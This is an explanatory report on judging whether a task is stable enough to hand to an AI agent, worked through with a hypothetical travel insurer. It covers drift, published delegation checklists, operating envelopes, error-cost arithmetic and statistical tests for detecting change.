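# Deciding which tasks are stable enough to hand to AI agents

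## What it means for a task to be stable

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools that can change things in the world. It might look up a booking, read a doctor's note and send a payment. Whether an organisation can safely leave such work to an agent depends partly on the agent's skill and partly on its task environment. The task environment is everything outside the agent that determines whether its action is right, including rules, records, tools, prices and other people. Roughly speaking, a task is stable when the right action for a given case today will still be right for the same case next month.

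A hypothetical travel insurer wants an agent to decide 1,000 small claims a week for lost bags, missed connections and unplanned hotel nights. A wrong decision costs the insurer $200 on average, counting mistaken payments, appeals and lost customers. A staff review costs $8 per claim. Staff audit a random 50 of each week's decisions, and the insurer revises its policy terms every 13 weeks. Letting the agent work alone would save the $8,000 a week it would cost to have staff review every claim, but 40 wrong decisions a week would cancel out that saving.

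### Noise, complexity, drift and abrupt change

People call a task "unpredictable" for several different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one they mean.

Noise is random variation in outcomes while the underlying rules stay the same. Suppose two travellers file near-identical claims for a lost suitcase. One is honest and the other still has the suitcase, but nothing in the files distinguishes them. The agent will always get some of these claims wrong. Noise also makes audit results vary from week to week. If the agent's error rate stays at 2%, auditors who check 50 claims a week will find one mistake on average, but three or more in about one week out of 13.

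A task's complexity depends on how much a decision-maker has to take into account and how the parts interact. For example, a claim for a missed connection is complex if it involves two tickets from two airlines and a strike that one of them announced in advance. Such a claim could stay that complex for ten years. An ordinary test before an agent starts work will usually show if it lacks the skill for these claims, so complexity is the least likely of these problems to go unnoticed.

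Volatility is how often and how far the underlying rules or conditions change, and it makes good test results go out of date. This change is usually called drift. In input drift, the mix of cases changes but the right action for each case does not. For example, when the ski season starts, the agent sees more broken legs and fewer lost surfboards. In rule drift, the right action for the same case changes. For example, a five-hour delay that qualified for payment last week no longer does. Machine-learning researchers call rule drift concept drift, though many use that name more loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, applies it to a change in the cases, in the answers that go with them, or in both.

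Some researchers add that a change must be unforeseeable to count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not count the temperature change between summer and winter, because the cycle is part of the pattern. By that standard, the rise in delay claims every winter is not drift for an insurer with ten years of records. But an agent with only 13 weeks of summer records could not foresee the rise, so for the agent it is effectively drift.

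The speed of change also matters. As hotel prices gradually rise, a bill that once looked inflated becomes ordinary. Gradual change gives the auditors time, but each week's change is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Abrupt change is easier to see afterwards but costs more until somebody notices it. If an airline collapses overnight and the agent starts to get 20% of claims wrong, one week costs the insurer $40,000. The worst changes are abrupt ones that nobody tells the agent about. The insurer can warn the agent about its own revisions, since everyone knows the date in advance, if not the content.

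A change can also break an agent without altering the rules. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes changes in what determines an outcome from changes elsewhere that only disturb the observed associations. Suppose most claims from one booking site used to be fraudulent because a gang used it, but the gang has since moved on. The same facts still make a claim valid, but an agent that had learned to treat the site as a sign of fraud now refuses honest customers. An agent that had learned to check the flight record instead would be unaffected.

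Finally, the agent can itself cause the change, because claimants learn what it approves. For example, it might pay any hotel bill that comes with a letter from the airline, and within a month such letters could be common, some of them forged. The insurer cannot find this kind of change in its old records, because they date from before the agent was used, so a task that was stable in the past can become unstable as soon as the agent starts.

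### When a judgement deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must contain cues that relate stably to what happens next, and the person judging must have had a proper chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had long studied how intuition goes wrong and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was remarkably good. They call an environment "high-validity" when it meets the first condition. Firefighting and medicine come fairly close, but the cues for predicting a single stock's future price have almost no validity.

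A task can have high validity even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game, although even the best player loses many hands, because the odds stay the same from one evening to the next and a good bet remains a good bet. The lost-suitcase claims are noisy but stable in the same way. If one in 50 such claims is false, year after year, the insurer can work out what its mistakes will cost and accept the loss.

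Confidence cannot replace either condition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain after learning this. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from the consistency of the available information, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can produce a lot of it. For example, a forged letter and a forged receipt can inspire confidence because they agree with each other.

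They were writing about human intuition, but the two conditions concern the environment and the opportunity to learn, so the conditions seem to apply to anything that learns from past cases. The insurer could easily meet one without the other. Flight records and policy terms are excellent cues, but an agent that learned from last year's decisions learned terms that may have changed. Kahneman and Klein also want feedback to be rapid and unequivocal, and the audit provides that for only 50 decisions in 1,000. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer who then gives up without appealing, it gets no feedback from that customer.

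Feedback can even mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without hand-washing between patients, and so made the predictions come true. Similarly, the insurer's AI agent might refuse a certain kind of claim until people stopped filing it, leaving a record with very few successful appeals.

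More encouragingly, Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists insurance analysts among the professions in which real expertise develops. The review lists auditors both there and among the professions that perform poorly, perhaps because they are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting fraud. Deciding small claims probably also combines two different tasks, comparing a delay with the policy terms and recognising a claim for a suitcase that never existed, and the insurer has no reason to assume that both are equally stable.

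### The stable-world principle

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist known for work on simple rules of thumb, proposes the stable-world principle in *Psychological AI* (2023). It holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, such as chess and Go. The principle rests on an old distinction in decision theory between risk, where one knows all possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a lottery, and uncertainty, where one cannot even list the outcomes. In *Heuristics*, Neth and Gigerenzer (2015) cite banks' value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank stands to lose, as an example of confusing the two, and say those models missed every financial crisis. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, Gigerenzer went further and said that algorithms "are not good" where human behaviour is involved or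 someone has to predict the future.

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related doctor visits from Google searches. Google's engineers examined 50 million search queries, picked 45 variables and trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, from which it learned that flu comes in winter. When swine flu arrived in spring 2009, the model's estimates were too low for months. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, after which the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Google eventually shut the model down. Gigerenzer and colleagues later compared it with the simple rule that this week's figure will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was off by 9% on average and Google's model by 20%.

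This is good evidence that a model fitted to the past can fail badly when the world changes. It is weaker evidence against complexity itself, because the two models also used different data: Google's original model used search queries, while the simple rule used the latest count of doctor visits. Gigerenzer also reports a study in which the simple rule was competitive one to two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four.

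The principle also treats two requirements as one. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, a 2025 paper on medical AI, separates them. The situation has to be predictable from the available observations, and it must not change unexpectedly. Poker meets the second requirement but only partly meets the first. Some of Gigerenzer's other examples, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime, may have more to do with noise than with change.

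The strong version of the principle now looks wrong. ForecastBench is a test in which AI systems and people assign probabilities to future events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern novel, one-off events. The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest between bots and a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals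 led the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a difference that is not statistically significant. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that language models are now close to the best people, having written a year earlier that they could not compete.

Agents that forecast well in a changing world probably don't do so by extrapolating numbers better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, finds no established advantage for language models over specialised models at numerical extrapolation. Agents add the ability to fetch evidence, use tools and revise their forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date material and filters the results for relevance and recency. This filtering is close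 to Gigerenzer's advice to rely on the latest information when the world may have changed, although Cassi's system uses a very complex algorithm to do it.

This is only limited reassurance for the insurer. A forecaster scores well if things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, but the agent has to decide whether to pay or refuse each claim. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will follow if something else happens first. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on those questions. An agent faces a conditional question whenever it acts, such as what will happen if it pays a claim.

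### What the agent can see

If AI forecasters do better because they get fresh information, then a task's stability depends partly on what information the agent has. Suppose the insurer pays hotel bills without an itemised receipt up to a nightly limit, and resets the limit every Monday to follow local prices. One agent looks up the current limit before each decision. Its rule is always "ask for a receipt if the bill is above the limit", and it treats the limit as a fact about the case, like the date or the city. A second agent remembers the limit from the week it was set up. For this agent, the right answer for identical bills can change between May and June even though nothing in its information has changed. If the limit falls and 60 of the week's claims land between the old figure and the new one, the second agent gets all 60 wrong. Those errors cost $12,000, which is more than having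 staff review every claim that week.

The second agent lacks what *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls "hidden context", which is information that helps determine the right answer but is missing from what the model observes. When the hidden context changes, the right answers change but the cases look the same, so nobody can detect the change from the cases alone. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) adds that when the context is fixed, the data come from a distribution that doesn't change. So much of what looks like volatility in a task may come from information missing from the agent's data.

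An accident in epidemic forecasting shows how much the view can matter. Google's ERA, a system that uses language models to write forecasting software, appeared to beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by 11% on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found the reason. ERA had made its forecasts after the fact, from corrected figures, while its rivals had worked in real time from whatever hospitals had reported so far. Where later corrections moved the latest figure by 1% or less, the two were level. Where corrections moved it by more than a quarter, ERA's error score was 31% lower. The disease and the weeks were the same for both, and virtually all of the lead came from seeing better numbers. (A revised version then competed in real time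 in 2025/26 and topped the leader boards for all three diseases it forecast, which is awkward for anyone who still thinks that epidemics are beyond complex algorithms.)

Looking up a fact helps an agent only if somebody has recorded it where the agent looks, before the agent decides. The hotel limit easily meets this condition, but a new method of forging airline letters does not, because forgers do not publish their methods. The quarterly revision of the terms meets it only partly. The agent can read the new text, but if the text introduces an exclusion that nobody has applied yet, there are no decided cases to show what it means. Looking things up also makes the agent depend on its sources, so an agent that trusts the limits page will apply any mistake on it.

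With those reservations, a better definition is that a task is stable for a given agent when the right action, given all the information the agent has when it decides, stays the same over time. The insurer can therefore make a task more stable without changing anything in the outside world, by giving the agent an up-to-date source for the facts that change.

### The comparison with people

Volatile conditions hurt people's performance too. Claims staff also remember old limits, and they receive new terms on the same Monday as the agent. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. An agent's error rate after a change therefore means little on its own, and the insurer should compare it with how staff would have done with the same claims in the same week.

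In the example, if the agent's error rate is *a* and the staff's is *h*, a claim costs 200*a* dollars when the agent decides it and 8 + 200*h* dollars when a person does, ignoring the agent's running costs. The agent is therefore cheaper as long as *a* is less than *h* + 0.04. If staff errors rise to 5% in the week after a revision and the agent's rise to 8%, the agent makes more errors than staff but still costs less, $16 a claim against $18. If the agent's error rate reaches 15%, it costs $30 a claim, and the insurer should have staff decide claims again.

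Older studies comparing people with algorithms mostly favour the algorithms. Kahneman and Klein report an analysis of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, in which statistical or mechanical methods did better in 63, made no difference in 65 and did worse in 8. They think algorithms do better when cues are weak, because algorithms find faint patterns and apply them consistently, and when a task is highly predictable, mainly because people's attention lapses. They approve of replacing loan officers with algorithms. But the tasks in those studies were mostly noisy or complex, which is different from changing, and Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm suits a task only if changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. They also want people to keep watching for such changes, but they note evidence that operators grow passive once an algorithm is in charge,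 so an employee who only glances at an agent's decisions may miss changes that an employee making the decisions would notice.

Consistency is also a liability when the rules change. Ten claims handlers will be out of date in different ways, and one of them will probably have read the memo and will tell the others. An agent with an old limit applies it to every claim until somebody stops it. Two workforces with the same average error rate over a year can therefore carry quite different risks in a bad week. People may also be better at sensing that a case is strange, which Klein regards as a mark of expertise, as when a physician realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category. It is hard to say how much of this advantage comes from perception and how much from talking to colleagues. The difference matters because the insurer could give the agent the information that colleagues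 share.

People and AI both handle some changes badly. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year at 5%, and AI then solved one. On the morning after an airline collapses, an insurer's staff and its AI agent may both be guessing about the resulting claims. The insurer might lose least by letting neither decide those claims until it has worked out what its terms require.

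## Screening a task and writing down what it depends on

An organisation can do much of this assessment on paper, before anyone builds an agent. Researchers, industry groups and at least one government have published checklists. Most of them cover how complex a task is, how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. Hardly any have a separate entry for how often the rules change, and the clearest one is nine years old.

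### Stability in the published checklists

In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) listed eight criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. The seventh is that the pattern the software has to learn should not change rapidly. They added that success depends on how fast the pattern changes compared with how fast new training data arrive. Spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive much faster than spammers change their methods.

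The insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, but a claim is useful for training only once somebody has established the right decision. Staff audit only 50 claims a week, or 650 between revisions of the terms. If a new clause affects 2% of claims, the auditors will see about one such claim a week, or about 13 before the terms change again. By the 2017 criterion, software probably couldn't learn that clause in time.

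However, the criterion assumes that software learns a rule from examples. A current agent can read the new clause on the day it takes effect, so for written rules the insurer should compare the rate of change with how quickly the new text reaches the agent. The original comparison still applies to new kinds of forgery. Another of the eight criteria is more outdated. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell considered tasks with long chains of reasoning unsuitable, but newer checklists recommend agents for exactly those tasks.

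The newer checklists mostly combine changes in the task with other difficulties. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classifies agents under seven headings. Its "predictability" heading concerns whether the agent gives the same output for the same input. Changes in the task fall under "environment", a single scale from simple to complex that also covers missing information, uncertain outcomes and the behaviour of other actors. The insurer's lost-suitcase claims, which are noisy but stable, could therefore get the same score as its exposure to sudden airline failures.

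In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind give a longer list of eleven task characteristics, including cost, duration and reversibility, but they also leave out volatility. The closest characteristic is "uncertainty", which covers ambiguity about the environment, the inputs or the chance of success. They discuss change under supervision, where they write that an organisation can rely on fixed checks in a stable environment, but that people should step in as needed in an uncertain one. So in their scheme volatility mainly affects how closely to supervise a task, and has less influence on whether to delegate it.

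Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a similar approach. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists ten factors for judging the risk of a proposed use, five about the harm a failure would do and five about how likely a failure is. The rate of change isn't among them, although IMDA says the list is incomplete. Much later, the framework gives changes in regulation or business conditions as reasons to review an agent that is already working. Such reviews are sensible, but an organisation that first considers change at that stage may already have chosen the wrong task.

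*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, offers something closer to a formula. A manager rates how well structured the task is, how easily people can verify the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done this type of task so far. A table converts the ratings into one of four tiers of autonomy, or into a ban on using AI. The small claims are well structured, and errors in them would have moderate consequences. If staff could also verify the agent's decisions easily and the agent had a long, good record, the claims would reach tier 3, in which people check a sample of decisions afterwards, as the insurer has in mind.

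Stability affects the agent's record, though it isn't one of Bara's four ratings. Bara recommends at least three cycles in tier 1 before promotion, five in tier 2 and eight in tier 3. If a cycle lasts two weeks, as in Bara's software team example, an agent needs at least 32 weeks to reach tier 4. The insurer will have revised its terms twice by then, so much of the evidence for promotion will concern terms that no longer apply.

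Nearly all of this advice is based on judgement. The World Economic Forum drew on working groups and interviews, and IMDA on feedback from more than 60 companies. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates that still need testing, and Tomašev and colleagues offer a conceptual proposal. The advice may still be right, since people who have deployed agents have probably noticed real patterns. But nobody in this group tested whether agents went wrong less often on tasks that passed a screening than on tasks that failed it, so the insurer shouldn't treat a good score as a measured probability of success.

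### Agents for stable tasks, or for changing ones?

Some of the advice also seems contradictory, and a manager who followed all of it might conclude that agents are unnecessary for stable tasks and unsuitable for unstable ones. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell warn against tasks that change rapidly, and Gigerenzer's stable-world principle implies the same. Yet *STRIDE* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reserves agents for tasks with "inherent dynamism or evolving context". The World Economic Forum's playbook *AI Agents in Action* (2026) treats any fully scripted workflow as a job for ordinary automation. IMDA likewise says that deterministic workflows, which follow fixed steps, suit some uses better than agents do.

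Separating variety among cases from change in the rules resolves most of the conflict. Of two claims that arrive on the same morning, one may require a single flight record, while the other includes a doctor's note in Portuguese and a hotel bill that covers two families. That variety is a reason to use an agent, because nobody can write out all the steps in advance. Changing rules are a reason for caution, so the best tasks for an agent have varied cases and rules that rarely change.

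The playbook's main test is about variety. An agent is likely to be appropriate if the organisation can describe the goal and the constraints but not the steps. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, reach similar verdicts with their Agency Justification Record, a form that a team completes before it decides to build an agent. In their two examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges passes all six of the form's criteria, partly because nobody can fix the order of the steps and the clinical notes need interpretation. An agent that reviews software code fails four, because the rules are explicit and the expected gain is small, so they recommend a simpler AI pipeline.

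None of the six criteria concerns how often the rules change. The discharge agent, for example, would have to obtain authorisation from health insurers, who could change their requirements at any time. Arora and colleagues deal with change in a second document, which sets out what a team must retest when it replaces the agent's model. They consulted two experienced practitioners but haven't yet tested either document on working systems. Their requirement that the team state in advance how large an improvement would justify the agent is still worth copying, because it stops the team from inventing a justification afterwards. The target might be 20% fewer discharge delays over 90 patients.

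Asthana and colleagues, who work at IBM, come closest to measuring change, but their measure combines it with variety. They calculate a "True Dynamism Score" for each part of a task:

score = α*W* + β*V* − γ*M*

*W* is the variability of the workflow, *V* is the volatility of the tools and *M* is the instability of the AI model. The Greek letters are adjustable weights. A high score favours an agent. But *W* includes both inputs that need different steps and changes in the environment, so a task can score high for either reason. Oddly, the formula also counts unreliable tools in favour of an agent, although Asthana and colleagues write that such tools usually call for better error handling, not autonomous decisions.

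Their own examples show that the score mostly captures variety. Looking up today's exchange rate between the dollar and the euro scores 0.10, although the rate moves all day, because the lookup takes the same step every time. Checking documents for legal compliance scores 0.80, although the law usually changes far more slowly. A measure of volatility would rank the exchange rate task higher.

STRIDE is also the only one of these schemes with a quantitative test. On 30 tasks, it chose correctly between a single call to a language model, a guided assistant and an agent 92% of the time, apparently judged against experts' preferences. A simple rule based on reasoning depth and number of tools was right 68% of the time. Without the dynamism score, STRIDE's accuracy fell to 80%, a difference of about four tasks. Experts had also helped adjust the weights. The test is decent evidence that the method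 can reproduce expert opinion about which tool to use, but it didn't measure whether the agents then did their work well, or whether they still did it well a year later.

Separating variety from change isn't enough to screen a task, because agents handle some changes better than fixed scripts do. Suppose an airline redesigns the web page where it publishes delays. A fixed script looks for the figure in the old place and crashes, while an agent will probably find it. The redesign changes how to reach the right decision on a claim, but not what that decision is. However, an agent may pick the wrong figure from the new page and carry on deciding claims, whereas a crash would alert the insurer's staff that morning.

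"Small claims" is too broad a category for the insurer to screen. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until somebody can verify the outcome of each part, and the insurer can divide its task by stability in the same way. Comparing a recorded delay with the number of hours in the policy has little variety, so a short program can do it and look up the current number each time, even if the number changes weekly. Interpreting a bundle of receipts has a lot of variety but fairly stable rules, so it suits an agent. Forgeries are varied and keep changing, so the insurer should probably keep people closely involved in spotting them.

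### The operating envelope

Each part of the task can be handed over fully, partly or not at all. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is and where it operates. A person can operate the same agent, collaborate with it, advise it, approve its actions or only observe it. The insurer could let the agent decide some claims alone and require a person's approval for others, as long as the insurer records which claims need approval.

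The "operational design domain" of an automated vehicle is a useful model for such a document. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A car that drives itself on dry motorways might be hopeless in snow, but its makers don't have to prove that it is safe in snow if it never drives itself in those conditions. The World Economic Forum's 2025 paper uses SAE's levels to describe how autonomous an agent is, but the design domain seems more useful for judging stability.

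The equivalent for an agent is an operating envelope, a written list of the conditions under which it is allowed to work and there is evidence that it does. The insurer's envelope might cover claims of up to $500 for delays, lost bags and hotel nights, under the current edition of the terms, with documents in any of five languages and an airline that appears in the insurer's flight data. Staff would decide all other claims. If nobody has tested the agent on documents in one of the five languages, that language doesn't belong in the envelope, however confident the supplier is.

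The car's cameras can usually detect snow, but a claims agent may have no way of detecting that it has left its envelope. The danger comes from changes that nobody announces to the agent. For each condition, the insurer should therefore record who can change it, how often it changed in the past two years, whether anyone gives notice, whether the agent can read its current value, and what a missed change would cost. The insurer and the figures below are invented, and each wrong decision costs $200 as before.

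| Condition | Who can change it | Changes in two years | Notice | Can the agent read the current value? | Cost of a missed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy terms | The insurer | 8 | Yes, with a fixed date | Yes, but a new clause has no decided cases | $8,000 a week (40 claims) |
| Nightly hotel limit | The insurer's finance staff | 104 | Yes, every Monday | Yes | $12,000 a week (60 claims) |
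| Meaning of the flight data | The data supplier | 3 | Sometimes | No, only the figures themselves | $20,000 a week (100 claims) |
| Which airlines are operating normally | Airlines and their creditors | 5 | Rarely | Partly, from the news | $40,000 a week (200 claims) |
| Compensation law | Legislators and courts | 1 | Usually months | Yes | $6,000 a week (30 claims) |
| Methods of forgery | Dishonest claimants | Unknown | Never | No | $2,000 a week (10 claims) |

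The number of changes alone is a poor guide to risk. The hotel limit changes about 35 times as often as the meaning of the flight data, but it is probably the safer condition. The yearly loss from a condition is roughly the number of changes a year, times the share the agent misses, times the weeks before anybody notices, times the weekly cost. If the agent fails to load the new hotel limit 1% of the time and the error lasts a week, the expected loss is 52 × 0.01 × 1 × $12,000, or about $6,000 a year. The meaning of the flight data changes if, for example, the supplier starts measuring delays at departure instead of arrival without saying so. If the agent misses half of such changes and staff take three weeks to notice, the expected loss is 1.5 × 0.5 × 3 × $20,000, or $45,000 a year.

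The insurer can compare these losses with the $416,000 a year it would save on reviews, though staff would miss some of the changes too. It shouldn't just add up the rows, because the conditions don't change independently. An airline's collapse would disrupt the flight data, lead to claims that the terms weren't written to handle and attract fraudsters, all in the same week. The yearly average might look acceptable even if the losses in that week would be disastrous.

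Finding the counts is harder than it looks. Release notes, old memos and successive editions of the terms will supply some. Claims staff can supply others if asked when they last had to start doing something differently. These sources tend to miss changes that nobody announced, so the insurer should write "unknown" rather than zero for forgery methods. Even a true zero is only weak evidence that a condition is stable. If a condition changes at random 1.5 times a year on average, it still has a 5% chance of not changing at all in two years.

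Knowing who controls each condition is also useful, because the insurer can make some of them more stable. It could ask its policy team to publish ten worked examples with every new clause, so that the agent has some decided cases from the first day. It could also ask the data supplier to promise 30 days' notice in its contract. IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers make clear who is responsible for what, although its examples concern security, performance and data protection. The insurer can't arrange for forgers to give notice before they change their methods.

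The insurer should also record the agent's model, tools and instructions. These aren't part of the task environment, but Arora and colleagues point out that an agent isn't stable if they change while its specification stays the same. Evidence about last year's model may not apply to this year's. A suitable place to record all this is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile in the World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook, which sets out in seven parts what one agent may do in one workflow. It covers the systems and jurisdictions involved, the people responsible and the changes that would take the agent outside its intended use. The profile has no section for the history of each condition, so the insurer would need to add one.

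### When a changeable task is still acceptable

One of IMDA's case studies describes a task that changes often but in which mistakes are tolerable. Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, used an agent for internal IT requests. The company first scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo the action and whether human oversight was realistic. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee is satisfied, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

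Dayos's three questions don't include volatility, and a similar helpdesk shows why that may be reasonable. Suppose a company's agent handles 200 requests a week about passwords and faulty programs, and a wrong answer wastes $10 of an employee's time.

| Condition | Who can change it | Changes in two years | Notice | Can the agent read the current value? | Cost of a missed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
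| Steps for repairing each program | Software companies | 60 | Sometimes | Usually, from help pages | $400 a week (40 requests) |
| Which programs each team uses | Department heads | 25 | Rarely | Partly | $150 a week (15 requests) |
| The helpdesk software | Its supplier | 6 | Usually | Yes | $2,000 a week (all 200 requests) |
| Identity check before a password reset | The security team | 2 | Yes | Yes | $50,000 for a single intruder |

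This table lists 93 changes in two years, and the insurer's lists 17, not counting the hotel limit and the unknown number of new forgeries. But if a software update made the helpdesk agent wrong 20% of the time for a week, the company would lose $400, while the same error rate would cost the insurer $40,000. The insurer handles five times as many cases, but most of the difference comes from each mistake costing 20 times as much.

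Helpdesk mistakes do little harm because employees notice them immediately. Someone whose program still won't open knows that the repair has failed and can say so before the agent closes the request. This check covers every case and takes almost no effort. It also keeps working when the repair procedure changes, because the employee only needs to see whether the program works. By contrast, an insurance auditor who hasn't heard about a new clause will approve an outdated decision.

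The insurer can make errors in its own task less costly. Let *d* be the share of errors that somebody catches in time, *u* the cost of undoing one, and *c* the cost of an error that nobody catches. The average cost of an error is then *du* + (1 − *d*)*c*. Suppose the insurer holds each decision for two days before it takes effect, and an independent check during the hold catches three quarters of the errors, each costing $10 to undo. The average error then costs 0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $200, or $57.50.

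That makes a large difference to how much volatility the insurer can tolerate. If staff make mistakes on 2% of claims, a staff decision costs $12 on average, including the $8 review. Without the hold, the agent is cheaper only while its error rate is below 6%. With the hold, and ignoring the cost of the check, it is cheaper up to about 21%. An agent whose error rate jumped to 15% after a revision would cost about $9 a claim, so the insurer could reasonably leave it working while somebody fixed the problem. (Customers would still have to put up with more mistakes, and with a two-day wait for their money.)

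The calculation has a weak point, because *d* may itself change when the terms do. If the check uses the same outdated copy of the terms as the agent, it will catch none of the errors that a revision causes, and each will cost $200 again. The check therefore needs its own source of information, such as a fresh copy of the terms from the policy team or the airline's own confirmation of a delay.

Reversibility is also easy to overestimate. The insurer can pay a customer whom it wrongly refused, but only if the customer appeals or an auditor finds the mistake. It can ask a fraudster to return the money only after it learns which of last month's letters were forged. IMDA warns that an action becomes hard to undo once it creates further obligations, such as a contract. Dayos counts requests for access among its fully reversible cases, which seems optimistic, because withdrawing access to a confidential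 file doesn't undo what someone has already learned from it.

The helpdesk's last condition is dangerous for the same reason. The identity check changes only about once a year, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may have copied the company's files before anyone notices. The agent shouldn't have discretion over that step. IMDA recommends fixed technical limits over written instructions wherever possible, and an ordinary program could refuse every reset until the employee has passed the current check. The agent could still handle the rest of the conversation.

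Experts disagree about how far these protections can compensate for risk. Arora and colleagues reject an agent if its actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or if nobody can verify the outcome, however well the task does on other criteria. IMDA lists payments as an example of irreversible actions that should require human approval, although elsewhere it describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. Bara takes a more gradual approach, in which a lower tier of autonomy can compensate for worse consequences. The gradual approach seems right for small claims, because no single mistake can do the insurer much damage and the main danger is that hundreds of similar mistakes happen before anyone reacts.

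A limit on volume addresses that danger. Suppose the agent normally decides no more than 20 claims a day about any one airline. The insurer could set a limit of 30 and have an ordinary program send any further claims to staff. If the airline collapsed overnight and the agent got all 30 claims wrong, the errors would cost the insurer $6,000 on the first day. The limit would work even if the news had reached neither the agent nor the staff.

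## Measuring whether the task is changing

The operating envelope lists how often each condition changed in the past. Once the agent is working, the insurer also needs to detect new changes. It can examine incoming claims, the agent's behaviour, or audit results. Examining the claims costs almost nothing, because all 1,000 a week are already in the insurer's computers. Auditing costs $8 a claim and covers only 50 of those 1,000, but it provides the most direct evidence of whether the agent's decisions are still right.

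### Changes in the claims

Banks have long needed to check whether this year's loan applicants still resemble the people in the data behind their credit models. Their most widely used measure, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the cases into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ(*a* − *e*) · ln(*a*/*e*)

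Here *e* is a group's share of cases in a reference period, *a* is its share now, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Every group contributes zero or a positive amount, so growth in one group can't cancel out shrinkage in another.

Suppose flight delays made up 50% of claims last year, lost bags 30% and hotel nights 20%, and this month's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Delays contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.022, to the index, lost bags contribute nothing and hotel nights contribute 0.041, for a total of about 0.06. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. The insurer would get no alarm, although the share of hotel claims has risen by half.

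These levels are only conventions. *A critical review* points out that the value chance alone can produce depends on the numbers of cases and groups. With 1,000 claims in three groups and a long reference period, chance would push the index above 0.006 in only about one week in 20, so 0.06 is a real change. If the insurer used only the 50 audited claims, chance would push the index above 0.1 in about one week in 12. The index also becomes infinite when a group appears in one period but not the other, as would happen with the first claim of a new type.

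Two-sample tests take the number of cases into account. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the share of claims below each dollar amount last week and this week. With 1,000 claims in each week, a gap of about six percentage points is significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 claims in each, 0.6 points is enough, so a large company will get significant results from differences that don't matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant and none of the results mattered in practice. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes that cases are independent, which isn't true when one cancelled flight produces 80 claims.

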